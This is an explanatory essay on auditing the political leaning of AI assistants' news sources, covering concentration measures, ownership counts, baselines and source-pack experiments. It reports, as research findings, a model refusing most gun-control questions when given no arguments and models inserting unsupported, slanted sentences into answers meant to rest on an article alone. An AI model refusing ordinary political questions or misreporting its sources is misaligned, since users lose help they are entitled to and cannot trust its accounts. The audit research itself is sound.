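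An audit can calculate each outlet's share of citations per answer instead of per person. Suppose one outlet is the only source in 100 answers, and another is one of ten sources in 100 different answers. Each has 100 citations, or about 9% of the total. Auditors may already average each outlet's share across answers to limit the influence of very long source lists. Here, that average is 50% for the first outlet and 5% for the second. The difference matters most for an assistant that often cites a single page.

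Prat (2018), in *Media Power*, connects attention to elections. The paper defines a media organisation's power as its ability to get voters to make choices they would not make if reporting were unbiased. In the simplest version of the model, where voters take in as little news as the model allows, power is proportional to:

a / (1 − a)

Here a is the combined attention share of the organisation's outlets. Power rises faster than attention, from 0.25 at a share of 20% to 1 at 50%.

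The 2015 draft of *Media Power* shows how far this measure can diverge from an ordinary HHI. It cites HHIs of 545 for American radio, 253 for television stations and 191 for daily newspapers, all far below 1,500, the level at which US authorities then began to consider a market concentrated. Yet Prat calculated that News Corp, then the parent of Fox, could have swung an election decided by up to 22 percentage points. This upper limit assumes that the owner cares only about the result and that the audience neither discounts the bias nor switches away. Using the effects measured in earlier studies instead, Prat estimated that News Corp had a 9% chance of swinging a presidential election.

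An auditor who applies the formula to an assistant needs to know how people divide their attention, and citation lists don't show this. Suppose half of a population gets all its news from one assistant, and the other half divides its time equally between that assistant, a newspaper and a television channel. The assistant's attention share is 50% + 50%/3, or about 67%. If 40% of its citations go to one news agency, the agency's share through the assistant is about 27%. The formula gives the assistant a power of 2 and the agency a power of 0.36. The agency's figure is less certain because it assumes that users absorb a source's reporting in proportion to its citations, but most users may read only the assistant's summary.

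### Website, owner and producer

Whether the assistant or the agency is the source in that example depends on the level at which the auditor measures. The British regulator Ofcom's *Measurement framework for media plurality* (2015) separates the retail level, the title or brand that people use, from the wholesale level, the organisation that supplies and produces the news. It also adds up shares by ultimate owner. The framework covers online services that influence which news people see, even if they produce none, so it would cover an assistant. The Media Reform Coalition, a British campaign group, objected that including such intermediaries risks double counting. An auditor can avoid this by reporting the assistant's share of users' attention and the outlets' shares of the assistant's citations in separate tables.

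The same list of citations can give three different HHIs. In an invented example, an assistant cites 100 pages about the minimum wage.

| Website | Citations | Owner | Who wrote the pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| News agency | 10 | Agency | Agency |
| Web portal | 20 | Portal company | Agency |
| First newspaper | 20 | Media group | Agency (10), own staff (10) |
| Television channel | 20 | Media group | Own staff |
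| Second newspaper | 20 | Independent | Own staff |
| Local newspaper | 10 | Independent (another) | Agency |

Counting by website gives an HHI of 1,800, or 5.6 effective sources. Counting by owner gives the media group 40 citations and raises the HHI to 2,600. Counting by producer gives the agency 50 citations and raises the HHI to 3,400, or 2.9 effective sources. The agency's own site accounts for only a tenth of the citations, so counting by website would understate how much the assistant depends on the agency. Counting by producer can also lower the HHI if a large portal carries articles from many newsrooms.

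Grouping outlets by owner changes Google's figures more than OpenAI's in Yang's data. Nine of the 20 outlets that Google's models cited most belong to four owners. One owns CNET, ZDNET and PCMag; another owns Healthline and Medical News Today; a third owns CBR and Screen Rant; and a fourth owns the *Hindustan Times* and *Mint*. Combining outlets with the same owner raises the listed outlets' contribution to Google's HHI from 63 to 79. In OpenAI's list, *El País* and the sports paper *AS* share an owner, and combining them adds 12 points to the equivalent figure of 798.

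When two outlets with percentage shares a and b combine, the HHI rises by 2ab, which can be small even when the merger worries regulators. In 2017, 21st Century Fox, which Rupert Murdoch's family controlled, tried to take over the broadcaster Sky. Sky had about 6% of news references in Britain (mentions of sources when a survey asks people which ones they use), and Murdoch's News Corp had about 3%. Combining them would have raised the HHI by only about 36 points, but it would have created the third-largest news provider, and the competition authority recommended allowing the deal only if Fox gave up Sky News.

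Outlets with the same owner can still differ in viewpoint. When DMGT, the owner of the *Daily Mail*, bought the *i* newspaper, DMGT's share of references rose from 3.57% to 3.63%, but Ofcom thought the *i* would probably remain a distinct voice. Gentzkow and Shapiro point out that the FCC assumed more owners would bring more viewpoints, while admitting that it lacked conclusive evidence. Their own data showed little sign that two American newspapers with the same owner were more similar in slant than two with different owners. Readers' politics had a much stronger influence on slant. A count by owner is therefore a good guide to who could interfere with an assistant's sources, but not to how much those sources differ.

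### Many outlets, few views

Twenty equally cited outlets have an HHI of 500 whether they agree on everything or on nothing. To measure the range of views, an auditor has to bring in the distance between the outlets' leaning scores. Rao's quadratic entropy, named after the statistician C. R. Rao, does this:

Q = Σ Σ pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ

Here pᵢ and pⱼ are two outlets' shares as fractions, dᵢⱼ is the distance between their leaning scores, and the sum runs over every ordered pair. Q is the average distance between two citations picked at random. If every pair of different outlets were 1 apart, Q would equal 1 − HHI/10,000, so the HHI corresponds to the special case in which all outlets differ equally.

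In the following example, left-leaning outlets score −0.5, centrist ones 0 and right-leaning ones +0.5, and each assistant cites each of its outlets equally often.

| Outlets cited | HHI | Effective number | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty left-leaning | 500 | 20 | 0 |
| Five left-leaning, ten centrist, five right-leaning | 500 | 20 | 0.375 |
| One left-leaning, one right-leaning | 5,000 | 2 | 0.5 |

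In the mixed list of twenty, two citations picked at random have a 12.5% chance of coming from opposite sides, a distance of 1, and a 50% chance of being one centrist and one partisan, a distance of 0.5. Their average distance is therefore 0.125 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.375.

Q distinguishes between the two lists of twenty, which the HHI can't do. But Q is highest for the assistant with only two outlets, because citations are furthest apart when they all come from the two extremes. Maximising Q would push an assistant away from centrist reporting, so it makes sense to report Q with the HHI and treat neither as a target.

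Q also does not measure the direction of slant. With the same three scores, Yang's shares of left-leaning, centre and right-leaning citations give a Q of about 0.13 for OpenAI, 0.19 for Perplexity and 0.20 for Google. Google's models look the most varied, but pairs of one left-leaning and one centre outlet account for 0.19 of their 0.20. Any table that reports Q should therefore also include the left-leaning share minus the right-leaning share.

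The distances have the same weaknesses as the outlet scores used to calculate them. If the auditor has already scored the text of the retrieved pages, they can calculate Q from the distances between pages instead. Two opposed columns in the same newspaper then count as a difference of view, while twenty copies of one agency report do not.

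## Choosing a standard of comparison

None of these measures shows what an assistant's sources ought to look like. If 24% of an assistant's news citations go to left-leaning outlets, an auditor can call that a tilt only by comparing it with another mix of sources. Gentzkow and Shapiro compared newspapers with one another rather than with unbiased reporting. An auditor can likewise rank assistants without choosing a baseline, but the ranking won't show whether they all lean the same way.

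In an invented example, an assistant's news citations are 24% left-leaning, 75% centre and 1% right-leaning, close to Yang's figures for Perplexity. The left-leaning share is 23 percentage points larger than the right-leaning share. The table compares that gap with five baselines, whose numbers are also invented.

| Baseline | Left | Centre | Right | Left minus right | The assistant by comparison |
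|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional search on the same questions | 30% | 66% | 4% | 26 | 3 points further right |
| Articles available that day | 28% | 57% | 15% | 13 | 10 points further left |
| What the public reads | 25% | 45% | 30% | −5 | 28 points further left |
| Equal shares | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0 | 23 points further left |
| The most reliable available articles | 27.5% | 67.5% | 5% | 22.5 | 0.5 points further left |

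The same list of sources can lean slightly right, strongly left or hardly at all, depending on the standard of comparison. The smallest differences may also be due to chance. The variance of a lead is [L + R − (L − R)²]/n, where L and R are the left-leaning and right-leaning shares as fractions and n is the effective number of citations. If the assistant and the search each supply 455 effective citations, as in the earlier example of 200 answers, the margin of error on the comparison is about 6 points, or twice the 3-point lean to the right.

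In this example, left-leaning outlets make up almost the same share of the news the public reads (25%) as of the news the assistant cites (24%). The whole 28-point difference arises because the assistant cites centre outlets instead of the right-leaning ones the public reads.

### The case for and against each baseline

One possible baseline is a conventional search engine. Many people who ask an assistant about the minimum wage would otherwise have used one, so this comparison shows what changes when they switch. But Yang cites research by AllSides and by academics suggesting that Google tends to show more left-leaning sources. An assistant that reproduced Google's lean would appear to have none. This is a particular problem for assistants that draw on the same search engine. The Decoder reports that around 55% of the links in Google's AI Overviews on political topics come from Google's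 top ten results.

The search must use the same wording as the question to the assistant. *Search engines in polarized media environment* separated the results of Democratic, neutral and Republican queries (about 90,000, 129,000 and 86,000 results). It also sorted the sites into seven types and scored only the journalistic ones for political leaning. An auditor should sort both the search results and the assistant's citations this way, because a search page full of government sites isn't comparable with an assistant's news citations.

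One baseline is the pool of articles available on the day of the search. An assistant can't cite an article that doesn't exist, so this baseline separates its choices from the supply. *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* describes a pool of this kind, collected from Media Cloud, an archive of online news. For the US presidential election, the search terms covered the election itself, American politics in general, and elections in general. The choice of terms can slant the pool. Searching for "living wage" would probably return more articles by supporters of a higher minimum wage than searching for "wage mandate".

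The pool also reflects any lean in the press. The Batten School's *Not fake news* describes a study that found American political journalists to be much more liberal than the public. Judging by whom they followed on Twitter, almost one in six were to the left of Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Yet the study found no liberal bias in which news they chose to cover. This doesn't show that their articles are neutral or that the two sides publish equally many. A count of articles also gives a two-paragraph item the same weight as a long investigation, and counts an agency report again each time another site reprints it.

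One standard of comparison is what the public reads. Critics of Apple News, the news app on iPhones, have appealed to this standard, arguing that a service for the whole public should reflect what the whole public chooses. In 1190 Talk Radio's *Big Tech Bias* (2026), the media scholar Jeff McCall objects that the app featured no stories from Fox News even though Fox's website gets more clicks than any other American news site.

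A baseline drawn from the news people choose depends on how that choice is measured. *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news* (Mosleh, Allen and Rand, 2025) analysed over 10 million posts with news links on seven social media platforms. Right-leaning outlets were relatively more popular on Truth Social, Gab and GETTR, and left-leaning ones on Bluesky, Mastodon and LinkedIn. Popularity is also a poor guide to accuracy. Posts linking to the lowest-quality sites got about 7% more likes and shares than the same user's posts linking to the highest-quality sites.

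Web traffic covers more people than sharing does, but people may visit a news site for something other than politics, such as football scores. National rankings also include foreign outlets. *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* lists the German titles *Bild* and *Der Spiegel* among the most visited outlets in Austria.

Gentzkow and Shapiro compared American newspapers with a related standard, the slant that would earn each paper the most money. They estimated that slant from circulation figures and political donations by postal area, and found that the average paper was already close to it. American newspapers as a group therefore had little tilt relative to readers' demand, but this doesn't mean that their reporting was fair.

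A baseline of equal shares for each side needs no further data and can't inherit a lean from a search engine, the press or the public. But it depends on the cut-offs that define the sides and can require articles that are hard to find. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), a framework for auditing AI agents, called for politically balanced pools of ten search results for each of several questions about the US midterms. For three questions, the articles that assistants had cited in September 2026 included too few right-leaning ones, so filling the pools required searching for more. That shortage could reflect the assistants' choices as well as the supply of articles.

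Equal numbers don't guarantee equal quality either. The pool about one Senate candidate, Abdul El-Sayed, included an article that wrongly attributed views about 9/11 to him. An assistant that had to fill a quota might cite such an article over a more accurate one from the other side.

An audit can compare the assistant's sources with the most reliable ones, whatever their leaning. People who ask about the minimum wage presumably want correct figures, so it makes sense to prefer outlets that check their facts. In the invented example, the pool has 1,000 articles, of which 280 are left-leaning, 570 centre and 150 right-leaning. A reliability filter keeps 220, 540 and 40 of them, respectively. The left's lead over the right rises from 13 percentage points to 22.5, almost the same as its lead among the assistant's sources. Whether this clears the assistant of bias depends on whether the filter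 is fair.

### Two comparisons with Google News

Minici, Consonni and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure*, compared three models with the news aggregator Google News. Every evening from 15 to 21 May 2025, they asked GPT-4o-Mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash for the ten latest news articles on each of 24 topics, such as the war in Gaza and US tariffs. They compared the resulting 504 answers with 168 Google News searches on the same topics and days.

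| System | Links returned | Different outlets per topic | Leaning compared with Google News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google News | 1,677 | 19.82 | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 860 | 15.17 | Slightly further left |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1,252 | 13.14 | Further right |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 1,657 | 11.12 | Further right |

GPT-4o-Mini and Claude used significantly fewer outlets than Google News. Gemini also used fewer, but the difference was not statistically significant, and it returned only half as many links. A shorter list has room for fewer outlets, although the researchers report that adjusting for length did not change their results. List length can't explain GPT-4o-Mini's result, since the model returned almost as many links as Google News. GPT-4o-Mini was also the only model that spread its links significantly less evenly across outlets than Google News, as measured by the Gini coefficient.

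The researchers repeated the audit with 16 descriptions of the user that varied in age, sex, wealth and politics. None significantly changed the findings.

Two of the three models leaned right of Google News, whereas Yang found that models from all three companies cited far more left-leaning than right-leaning outlets. The studies used different models, questions and leaning scores, but both results could be true even if these had been the same. If Google News had a mean leaning of −0.6 on some scale and an assistant had −0.4, the assistant would be to the right of Google News but still to the left of zero.

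Google News also differs from the assistants in the kinds of sites it includes. It never returned Wikipedia, while Claude favoured official and campaigning sites such as the White House's and the American Civil Liberties Union's. Differences in the mix of site types could therefore explain part of any difference in political leaning. Minici and colleagues acknowledge that Google News was their main baseline and suggest adding ordinary Google Search.

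Jaidka and Furniturewala (2025), in *The News with ChatGPT*, made the same comparison on a much larger scale. They sent over 80,000 political queries about 11 countries to Google News and to a tool they call GPT-4o News, and collected 592,008 articles. The tool's articles were significantly less relevant and more controversial than those from Google News, but had slightly lower partisanship scores. According to Yang, the tool leaned left only slightly less than Google News, and the gap in quality was widest for queries about right-wing parties.

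An audit that measured only political leaning would have found a small improvement over Google News and missed the loss of quality. But the tool combined OpenAI's model with a separate news service, so the result may not apply to ChatGPT, which has its own search system.

### The Media Research Center's position

The Media Research Center (MRC), a conservative American watchdog group, treats heavy reliance on left-leaning outlets as bias. Its vice president Dan Schneider told Fox News in 2026 that chatbots "disproportionately rely on left-wing media". The Fox News article does not specify what proportion would be right. Google replied that its assistant Gemini "is designed to offer neutral responses", which describes Gemini's answers but not its sources.

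The MRC's work on Apple News shows its standard more clearly. *Apple News After Viral MRC Study, Ups Right-Leaning Outlets Inclusion* (2026), published on the MRC's own news site, NewsBusters, counted the app's top 20 stories each morning in February. Of the 530 stories from outlets that AllSides had rated, 400 (75%) came from left-leaning outlets and 8 (1.5%) from right-leaning ones. The MRC wrote that this was not balance. It didn't name a target, but equal shares is the closest of the five baselines. The size of the imbalance depends partly on AllSides' ratings. The MRC's examples of left-leaning headlines include one from the Associated Press, which Yang counts as centre.

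NewsBusters' *MRC Warns Trump Admin* (2025) examines 97 agreements between AI companies and publishers. It reports that, of the 39 with publishers AllSides had rated, 59% were with left-leaning outlets and 5% with right-leaning ones. The published counts (21 left, 14 centre and 2 right) add up to 37, not 39. More importantly, an agreement to license articles doesn't show how often an assistant cites them.

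### Are right-leaning outlets less reliable?

One reply to the MRC is that an assistant may select outlets for reliability. If raters give right-leaning outlets lower reliability scores on average, this will favour left-leaning outlets even if the assistant selects them without considering politics.

The MRC's counts show that NewsGuard and Ad Fontes rate left-leaning outlets higher than right-leaning ones. NewsGuard, a company that scores news sites out of 100 for credibility and transparency, gave left-leaning outlets an average of 93 and right-leaning ones 66, according to NewsBusters' *NewsGuard Leaves USA Today's Perfect Score Unchanged*. The *Washington Examiner*'s *Media 'watchdog' grades with heavy left-wing bias* reports a later MRC count of 91 and 66. The MRC also found that Ad Fontes rated 64% of left-leaning outlets and 32% of right-leaning ones as reliable, according to The Daily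 Wire.

*Affective and interactional polarization align across countries* (2023) found that right-wing Twitter users shared outlets with lower NewsGuard scores than left-wing users did in all six countries with available scores. Mosleh and colleagues found a correlation of −0.93 between how far right a platform's news leaned and the average quality of that news. They compared seven platforms, not individual outlets, so an auditor can't use the correlation to estimate how strongly a quality filter would shift an assistant's sources.

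The MRC sees the gap in scores as evidence that the raters are biased. In *The Left and Right Agree We're Biased*, Ad Fontes accepts that it rates more left-leaning than right-leaning outlets as highly reliable, but says there is no evidence that its analysts collude. It suggests that the market lacks reliable right-leaning outlets and that journalism has too few conservatives. This reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because raters can share a bias without colluding.

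Agreement between raters also doesn't rule out a bias they share. Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023), in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, compared six sets of expert ratings and found correlations between 0.32 and 0.86. The Complexity Science Hub's *NewsGuard*, which reports finding no bias against conservative outlets, cites this agreement. But Lin and colleagues warn that a bias common to all the raters would remain in their combined scores.

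Ratings by ordinary people from both parties are a better test. In *Fighting misinformation on social media using crowdsourced judgments of news source quality*, Pennycook and Rand (2019) had nearly 2,000 Americans rate their trust in 60 news sites. Republicans trusted mainstream outlets less than Democrats did, but when the researchers weighted the parties equally, the ratings correlated at 0.90 with those of professional fact-checkers. Mosleh and colleagues cite such results as a reason to doubt that political bias explains the lower ratings of right-leaning outlets.

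The 60 sites ranged from mainstream outlets to sites that publish invented stories. Raters who agree about those extremes can produce a high correlation even if they disagree about the outlets in between. The study is therefore strong evidence that fact-checkers didn't invent the difference between mainstream and fake news, but weaker evidence about how outlets such as Fox News and the *Guardian* compare. An assistant is more likely to have to choose between outlets like those two.

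Two studies of Twitter, now called X, support the view that a politically neutral rule can have unequal effects:

- Mosleh (2024), in *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences*, reports on 9,000 users who had posted election hashtags in 2020. Twitter later suspended 19.6% of those who had used a pro-Trump hashtag and 4.5% of those who had used a pro-Biden one. But the pro-Trump group had also shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites, whether fact-checkers or politically balanced groups of ordinary people rated the sites. The researchers say this doesn't rule out bias by the company.
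- Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, used X's Community Notes, where a note needs support from users with differing views. These users flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats. No expert raters were involved, but the study is about posts and not about news outlets.

This evidence makes it unlikely that the raters' politics explain the whole correlation. A preference for reliable sources can legitimately move an assistant's sources to the left.

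### How much a reliability filter can explain

The effect of a filter depends on its cut-off. Lin and colleagues published example scores that run from 0 to 1. The scored outlets include six that are clearly on the left and five that are clearly on the right.

| Minimum score | Left-leaning outlets that pass | Right-leaning outlets that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | All six: *Guardian* (0.75), HuffPost (0.72), MSNBC (0.59), Common Dreams (0.54), Raw Story (0.46), Daily Kos (0.41) | Fox News (0.53), Daily Caller (0.47) |
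| 0.5 | *Guardian*, HuffPost, MSNBC, Common Dreams | Fox News |
| 0.6 | *Guardian*, HuffPost | None |

Breitbart (0.30), Newsmax (0.29) and Gateway Pundit (0.11) fail at all three cut-offs. These are selected examples, so the counts don't represent the whole market, but they show how a small change in the cut-off can remove one side entirely. Yang used 0.5, at which Fox News counts as high-quality. NewsGuard's pass mark is 60 out of 100, but an auditor can't apply a cut-off from one scale to another, because a cut-off of 0.6 would exclude 80% of the sites that the fact-checkers rated and only 29% of those that Ad Fontes rated.

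The choice of ratings can reverse a finding. Minici and colleagues found that Claude's sources were slightly less factual than those of Google News according to Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings, but more reliable according to the ratings that Wikipedia's editors maintain.

The MRC's president, David Bozell, told The Washington Times (2026) that Apple has plenty of centre-right outlets to choose from. His argument has some force. The pass rates reported for Ad Fontes, 64% on the left and 32% on the right, would turn an evenly split pool into a list with two left-leaning sources for every right-leaning one. The invented assistant cites 24 left-leaning sources for every right-leaning one. To produce that ratio, the filter would need a pool in which left-leaning articles outnumbered right-leaning ones 12 to one.

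Applying the same pass rates to the invented pool of 1,000 articles, and again keeping 540 from the centre, leaves 179 left-leaning articles and 48 right-leaning ones. The left-leaning share is then 17 points larger than the right-leaning share, and the assistant is 6 points further left than this baseline. Reliability would explain some of the assistant's lean but not why it cites so few right-leaning outlets. This calculation applies outlets' pass rates to articles, so an auditor with real data should filter individual articles instead.

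### Choosing before collecting

An auditor who picks the baseline after seeing the results can reach almost any verdict, as the five comparisons show. Writing down the baseline in advance prevents this and lets the auditor collect the search results and articles on the same days as the answers.

The right baseline depends on the question. An auditor can use a company's promise to its users as the standard. In a February 2026 letter to Apple, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, wrote that favouring articles by viewpoint may be illegal if it contradicts a service's terms or its users' reasonable expectations. But a promise of neutrality doesn't specify a mix of sources, so an auditor would still need one of the other baselines to test it.

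For most audits, a conventional search and the pool of available articles make a good pair. The search shows whether the assistant changes what a user would have seen, and the pool shows whether it selects unevenly from what exists. A written plan for the minimum wage might specify:

- **Search:** the top ten Google results for each version of each question, collected from the same US location within an hour of the assistant's answer.
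- **Available articles:** every article on the minimum wage from a fixed list of outlets in the previous seven days, with the search terms listed and reprinted agency reports counted once.
- **Reliability:** the pool with and without a filter, using two sets of ratings and a cut-off chosen for each.
- **Comparison:** news outlets only, with the same leaning scores for the assistant and both baselines, and the difference in the left's lead as the main result.

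The auditor can include equal shares for left and right in the same table without further calculation, since the left's lead is already the distance from that baseline. If the assistant is 10 points left of the available articles but level with the search engine, the auditor should report both results. In that case the assistant and the search engine probably share a lean, so a user who switched from one to the other would see little change.

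## Testing whether the sources change the answers

An assistant can read mostly left-leaning pages and still give an even-handed answer, because the pages may report the same facts as right-leaning ones or the model may correct for their slant. It can also write a one-sided answer from balanced sources. These cases are hard to tell apart in ordinary use, since the model writes the queries that retrieve the sources. The auditor has to run an experiment in which the auditor, not the model, chooses the sources.

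### Two models, two packs of sources

The basic experiment crosses two models with two packs of sources. Each model answers the same questions after reading a left-leaning pack and again, in a fresh conversation, after reading a right-leaning one. Everything else stays fixed. The auditor then scores the answers from −1 (left) to +1 (right). Suppose these are the averages:

| | Left-leaning pack | Right-leaning pack | Change between packs |
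|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | −0.30 | +0.10 | 0.40 |
| Model B | −0.20 | +0.25 | 0.45 |
| Change between models | 0.10 | 0.15 | |

The source effect is the average change between packs, (0.40 + 0.45) / 2 = 0.425. The model effect is the average change between models, (0.10 + 0.15) / 2 = 0.125. The interaction is the difference between the two models' changes across packs, 0.45 − 0.40 = 0.05, so model B's answers change slightly more with the sources than model A's do.

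Here the pack matters more than three times as much as the model, but more extreme packs would have produced a larger source effect from the same models. To correct for this, the auditor can divide the source effect by the distance between the packs. If the packs' own texts score −0.5 and +0.5, that distance is 1.0, and the answers move 0.425 for each 1.0 the sources move. An assistant whose real sources sit 0.2 to the left of the baseline would then give answers about 0.085 further left. This estimate assumes that answers move in proportion to the sources, which the auditor can check with a third, mixed pack.

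The interaction is the hardest of the three to measure. If single answers have a standard deviation of 0.3 and the auditor collects 100 independent answers for each of the four combinations, the standard error is 0.03 for the source and model effects but 0.06 for the interaction. That is too large to distinguish an interaction of 0.05 from zero. The auditor would need about 1,130 answers per combination to have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction that small.

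The size of a source effect shows how much of any slant in the sources will reach the user. The effect isn't a fault in itself, because an assistant that ignored its sources would be useless for recent news.

### Building the packs

The packs should cover the same events, with the same number of pages and similar lengths, dates and quality. If the left-leaning pack on the minimum wage contains research reports and the right-leaning one contains angry columns, the experiment will partly measure the model's response to evidence. AllSides publishes roundups that group articles on the same story from outlets with different leanings. *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries* (2026) used about 17,000 such articles to test search systems, with equal numbers from left and right in the roundups. An auditor can put the left-leaning article from each roundup into one pack and the right-leaning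 article into the other.

An auditor who runs their own retrieval system can also reorder the search results without changing the collection. *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) controls the lean of the retrieved passages this way. With a commercial model, it is simpler to switch off search in the developer interface and paste the pack into the prompt, so that the model can't fetch other pages. The auditor should shuffle the pages, and run the experiment with and without the publishers' names to find out whether the model responds to the text or to the outlet's reputation.

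Stored facts about the user also need to stay the same. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, a memory that identified the user as a Republican moved the first three cited sources an average of 0.12 points to the right across six models, equivalent to replacing a left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in about every fifth answer. The shift was statistically significant for only two models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. A pack experiment prevents memory from changing the sources, but memory might still change how the model writes about them.

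### Adding a condition without search

A third condition, in which each model answers without sources, gives a rough picture of what the model's weights contribute. If model A scores −0.25 without sources, the left-leaning pack moved its score by only 0.05 and the right-leaning pack by 0.35. But this condition is a poor baseline for measuring these shifts.

A model without search has no information about this week's Senate race. It may also have been trained on years of articles from the outlets in the packs, so switching off search doesn't remove those outlets' influence. Some models also refuse political questions unless they are given something to read. *MillStone* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) asked models to take a side on disputed issues, and Claude Opus 4 refused 83% of the time on gun control when the prompt contained no arguments. Such refusals disappeared once the prompt contained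 arguments, even balanced ones. An average over the few answers that remain without sources would describe a small and unusual group.

Giving a model any document can also change its answers, whichever way the document leans. In *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025) had six open models choose between a liberal and a conservative answer to questions such as how the minimum wage affects workers and businesses. On a scale from −1 (always liberal) to +1 (always conservative), the smallest Llama model scored −0.85 without a document. The researchers then gave it the best-matching document for each question. Those documents also leaned liberal, at −0.43, yet the model's score rose to −0.50. The two larger Llama models and a Mistral model changed in much the same way.

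When Kim and colleagues varied the documents, more conservative ones led to more conservative answers. An auditor who compared only search on with search off would instead conclude that liberal documents made these models less liberal. A balanced set of documents is therefore a better baseline than no documents.

*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), a Swiss study, found a similar move towards the centre. Models agreed most with left-wing parties on a questionnaire about general political positions, but with centre parties on actual referendum proposals. The questions and the accompanying detail both differed, so the study doesn't show which caused the shift.

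### How far answers follow the documents

To vary the documents, Kim and colleagues retrained a retriever, the small model that picks which document the language model sees. They selected 20 versions whose choices ran from mostly liberal to mostly conservative, and connected each to the six language models. For every model, the lean of the answers rose roughly in a straight line with the lean of the documents:

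lean of answers = s × lean of documents + lean of the model alone + error

The slope s is the source effect per unit for one model, and the interaction is the difference in s between models. These differences were large, and the two Gemma models responded least to the sources. The documents had to lean conservative by 0.04 to bring the largest Llama model's answers to zero, by 0.40 for the smallest Llama model and by 0.53 for Mistral. The same change in sources could therefore correct one model's answers but leave another's slanted.

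A straight line fits the results of the *MillStone* experiment less well. Triedman and Shmatikov took 107 disputed issues, with arguments for each side, from ProCon, a website of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Five models answered neutral questions on all the issues, and four more models answered questions on only the ten most divisive. The prompts contained no arguments, arguments for one side only, three arguments for one side and one for the other, or an equal number for each side.

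Some answers reversed depending on which arguments the model was given. With no arguments, Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers split evenly on whether to take down historic statues. Given only arguments for removal, it favoured removal every time, and given only arguments against, it opposed removal 97% of the time. When the arguments were split three to one, its answers matched the majority 93% of the time if most arguments favoured removal, but only 59% of the time if most opposed it.

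When Llama 3.1 405B was given only criticism of the Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health insurance law, it always took the critical position. When the pack also contained one argument for the law, it did so only 7% of the time. Perhaps the model already leaned towards the law and needed only one supporting source. Testing only one-sided packs would have suggested that the sources determined the model's answers, while testing only a three-to-one pack would have suggested that they had little effect. Search results are usually mixed, so packs with realistic mixtures matter more than one-sided ones.

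The study's summary measure, an open-mindedness score from 0 to 100, counts a change only if a model's most common position flips, so it doesn't measure the source effect. A model whose support fell from 95% to 55% would gain no points. Scores of 5 to 7 on the full set of issues therefore don't mean that arguments barely affected the models.

Both experiments made the models choose a side, which can turn a slight shift in emphasis into a full reversal. An assistant answering an ordinary question can present both sides, and its answer might change much less.

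### Different models, same source

Other studies hold the source fixed and compare models. In *Directional Hallucinations* (2026), Wang, Cunningham and colleagues gave four models 21,727 political news articles, one at a time, and asked a neutral question about each. The models had to answer from the article alone. A checking program found that 8% of GPT-4o mini's sentences and 21% of a DeepSeek model's contradicted the article or had no support in it. A second program classed 67.5% of these sentences as left-leaning rather than right-leaning.

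When the article came from the right, 63.2% of the unsupported sentences were labeled left-leaning. The published figures imply that the share was about 70% when the article came from the left. Because the difference is only about seven points, whatever the models added seems to have come mostly from their weights. However, the researchers tested the shares against 50%, which is a fair standard only if the labeling program misjudges both sides equally often. They had trained it on whole articles, and it may behave differently on single sentences. The share of left-leaning labels among the supported sentences would be a better baseline.

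The results are different when models summarise balanced sets of articles. In *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026), models summarised equal numbers of left-leaning, centre and right-leaning articles. Small Qwen2.5 models produced 44% to 54% left-leaning content, while two Gemma 3 models produced 63% and 66% right-leaning content. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) had four models summarise centrist reports on 1,018 political events. Gemini's summaries were closer than the other models' to right-leaning coverage of the same events, and GPT's leaned slightly left.

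These studies disagree on whether models lean left or right of centre because each measure has a different zero point. They agree more on how models compare with each other. Kim and colleagues and *When Bigger Isn't Better* both place Gemma models to the right of Llama models, although one places the Llama models left of centre and the other places them right of it. For the same reason, an auditor can trust the differences between the four scores in the crossed experiment more than the scores themselves.

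### Ideological texts in a retrieval system

In *Uncovering Ideological Bias in RAG with Lexical Multidimensional Analysis*, Salari, Nunes Delfino and colleagues (2026) tested how far answers take up the ideology of a document collection. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means giving a model retrieved text. They analysed the vocabulary of 1,117 academic articles on COVID-19 treatments and selected six groups of five texts. One group promoted hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that health agencies did not approve for COVID-19. Others covered topics such as research ethics and mental health.

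Four older models answered 36 questions, five times each, with and without passages from the matching group. The researchers measured how similar the answers were to that group's texts, where 1 is the maximum. With the passages, average similarity across the groups and models rose from 0.77 to 0.83 in meaning and from 0.75 to 0.80 in wording. The paper's text and table differ on which of these increases were statistically significant, but the p-values in the table are below 0.05 for both.

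The prompt is a bigger problem than the statistics because it instructed the models to use only the retrieved passages and ignore prior knowledge. The increase therefore partly measures how well the models followed that instruction. Similarity is also a weak measure of ideology, because an answer that rejects hydroxychloroquine uses many of the same words as one that recommends it.

One of the paper's examples shows this weakness. Without any retrieved passages, Gemini 2.0 Flash answered that hydroxychloroquine with azithromycin, an antibiotic, was not an effective treatment. When the prompt included a description of the ideology and an instruction to reflect it, Gemini's answer called the combination promising. Yet with that prompt, Gemini's similarity to the texts promoting hydroxychloroquine fell from 0.81 to 0.75. The scores pool many answers and this is only one, but a similarity score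 that can fall when a model adopts a position can't replace a score of the position itself.

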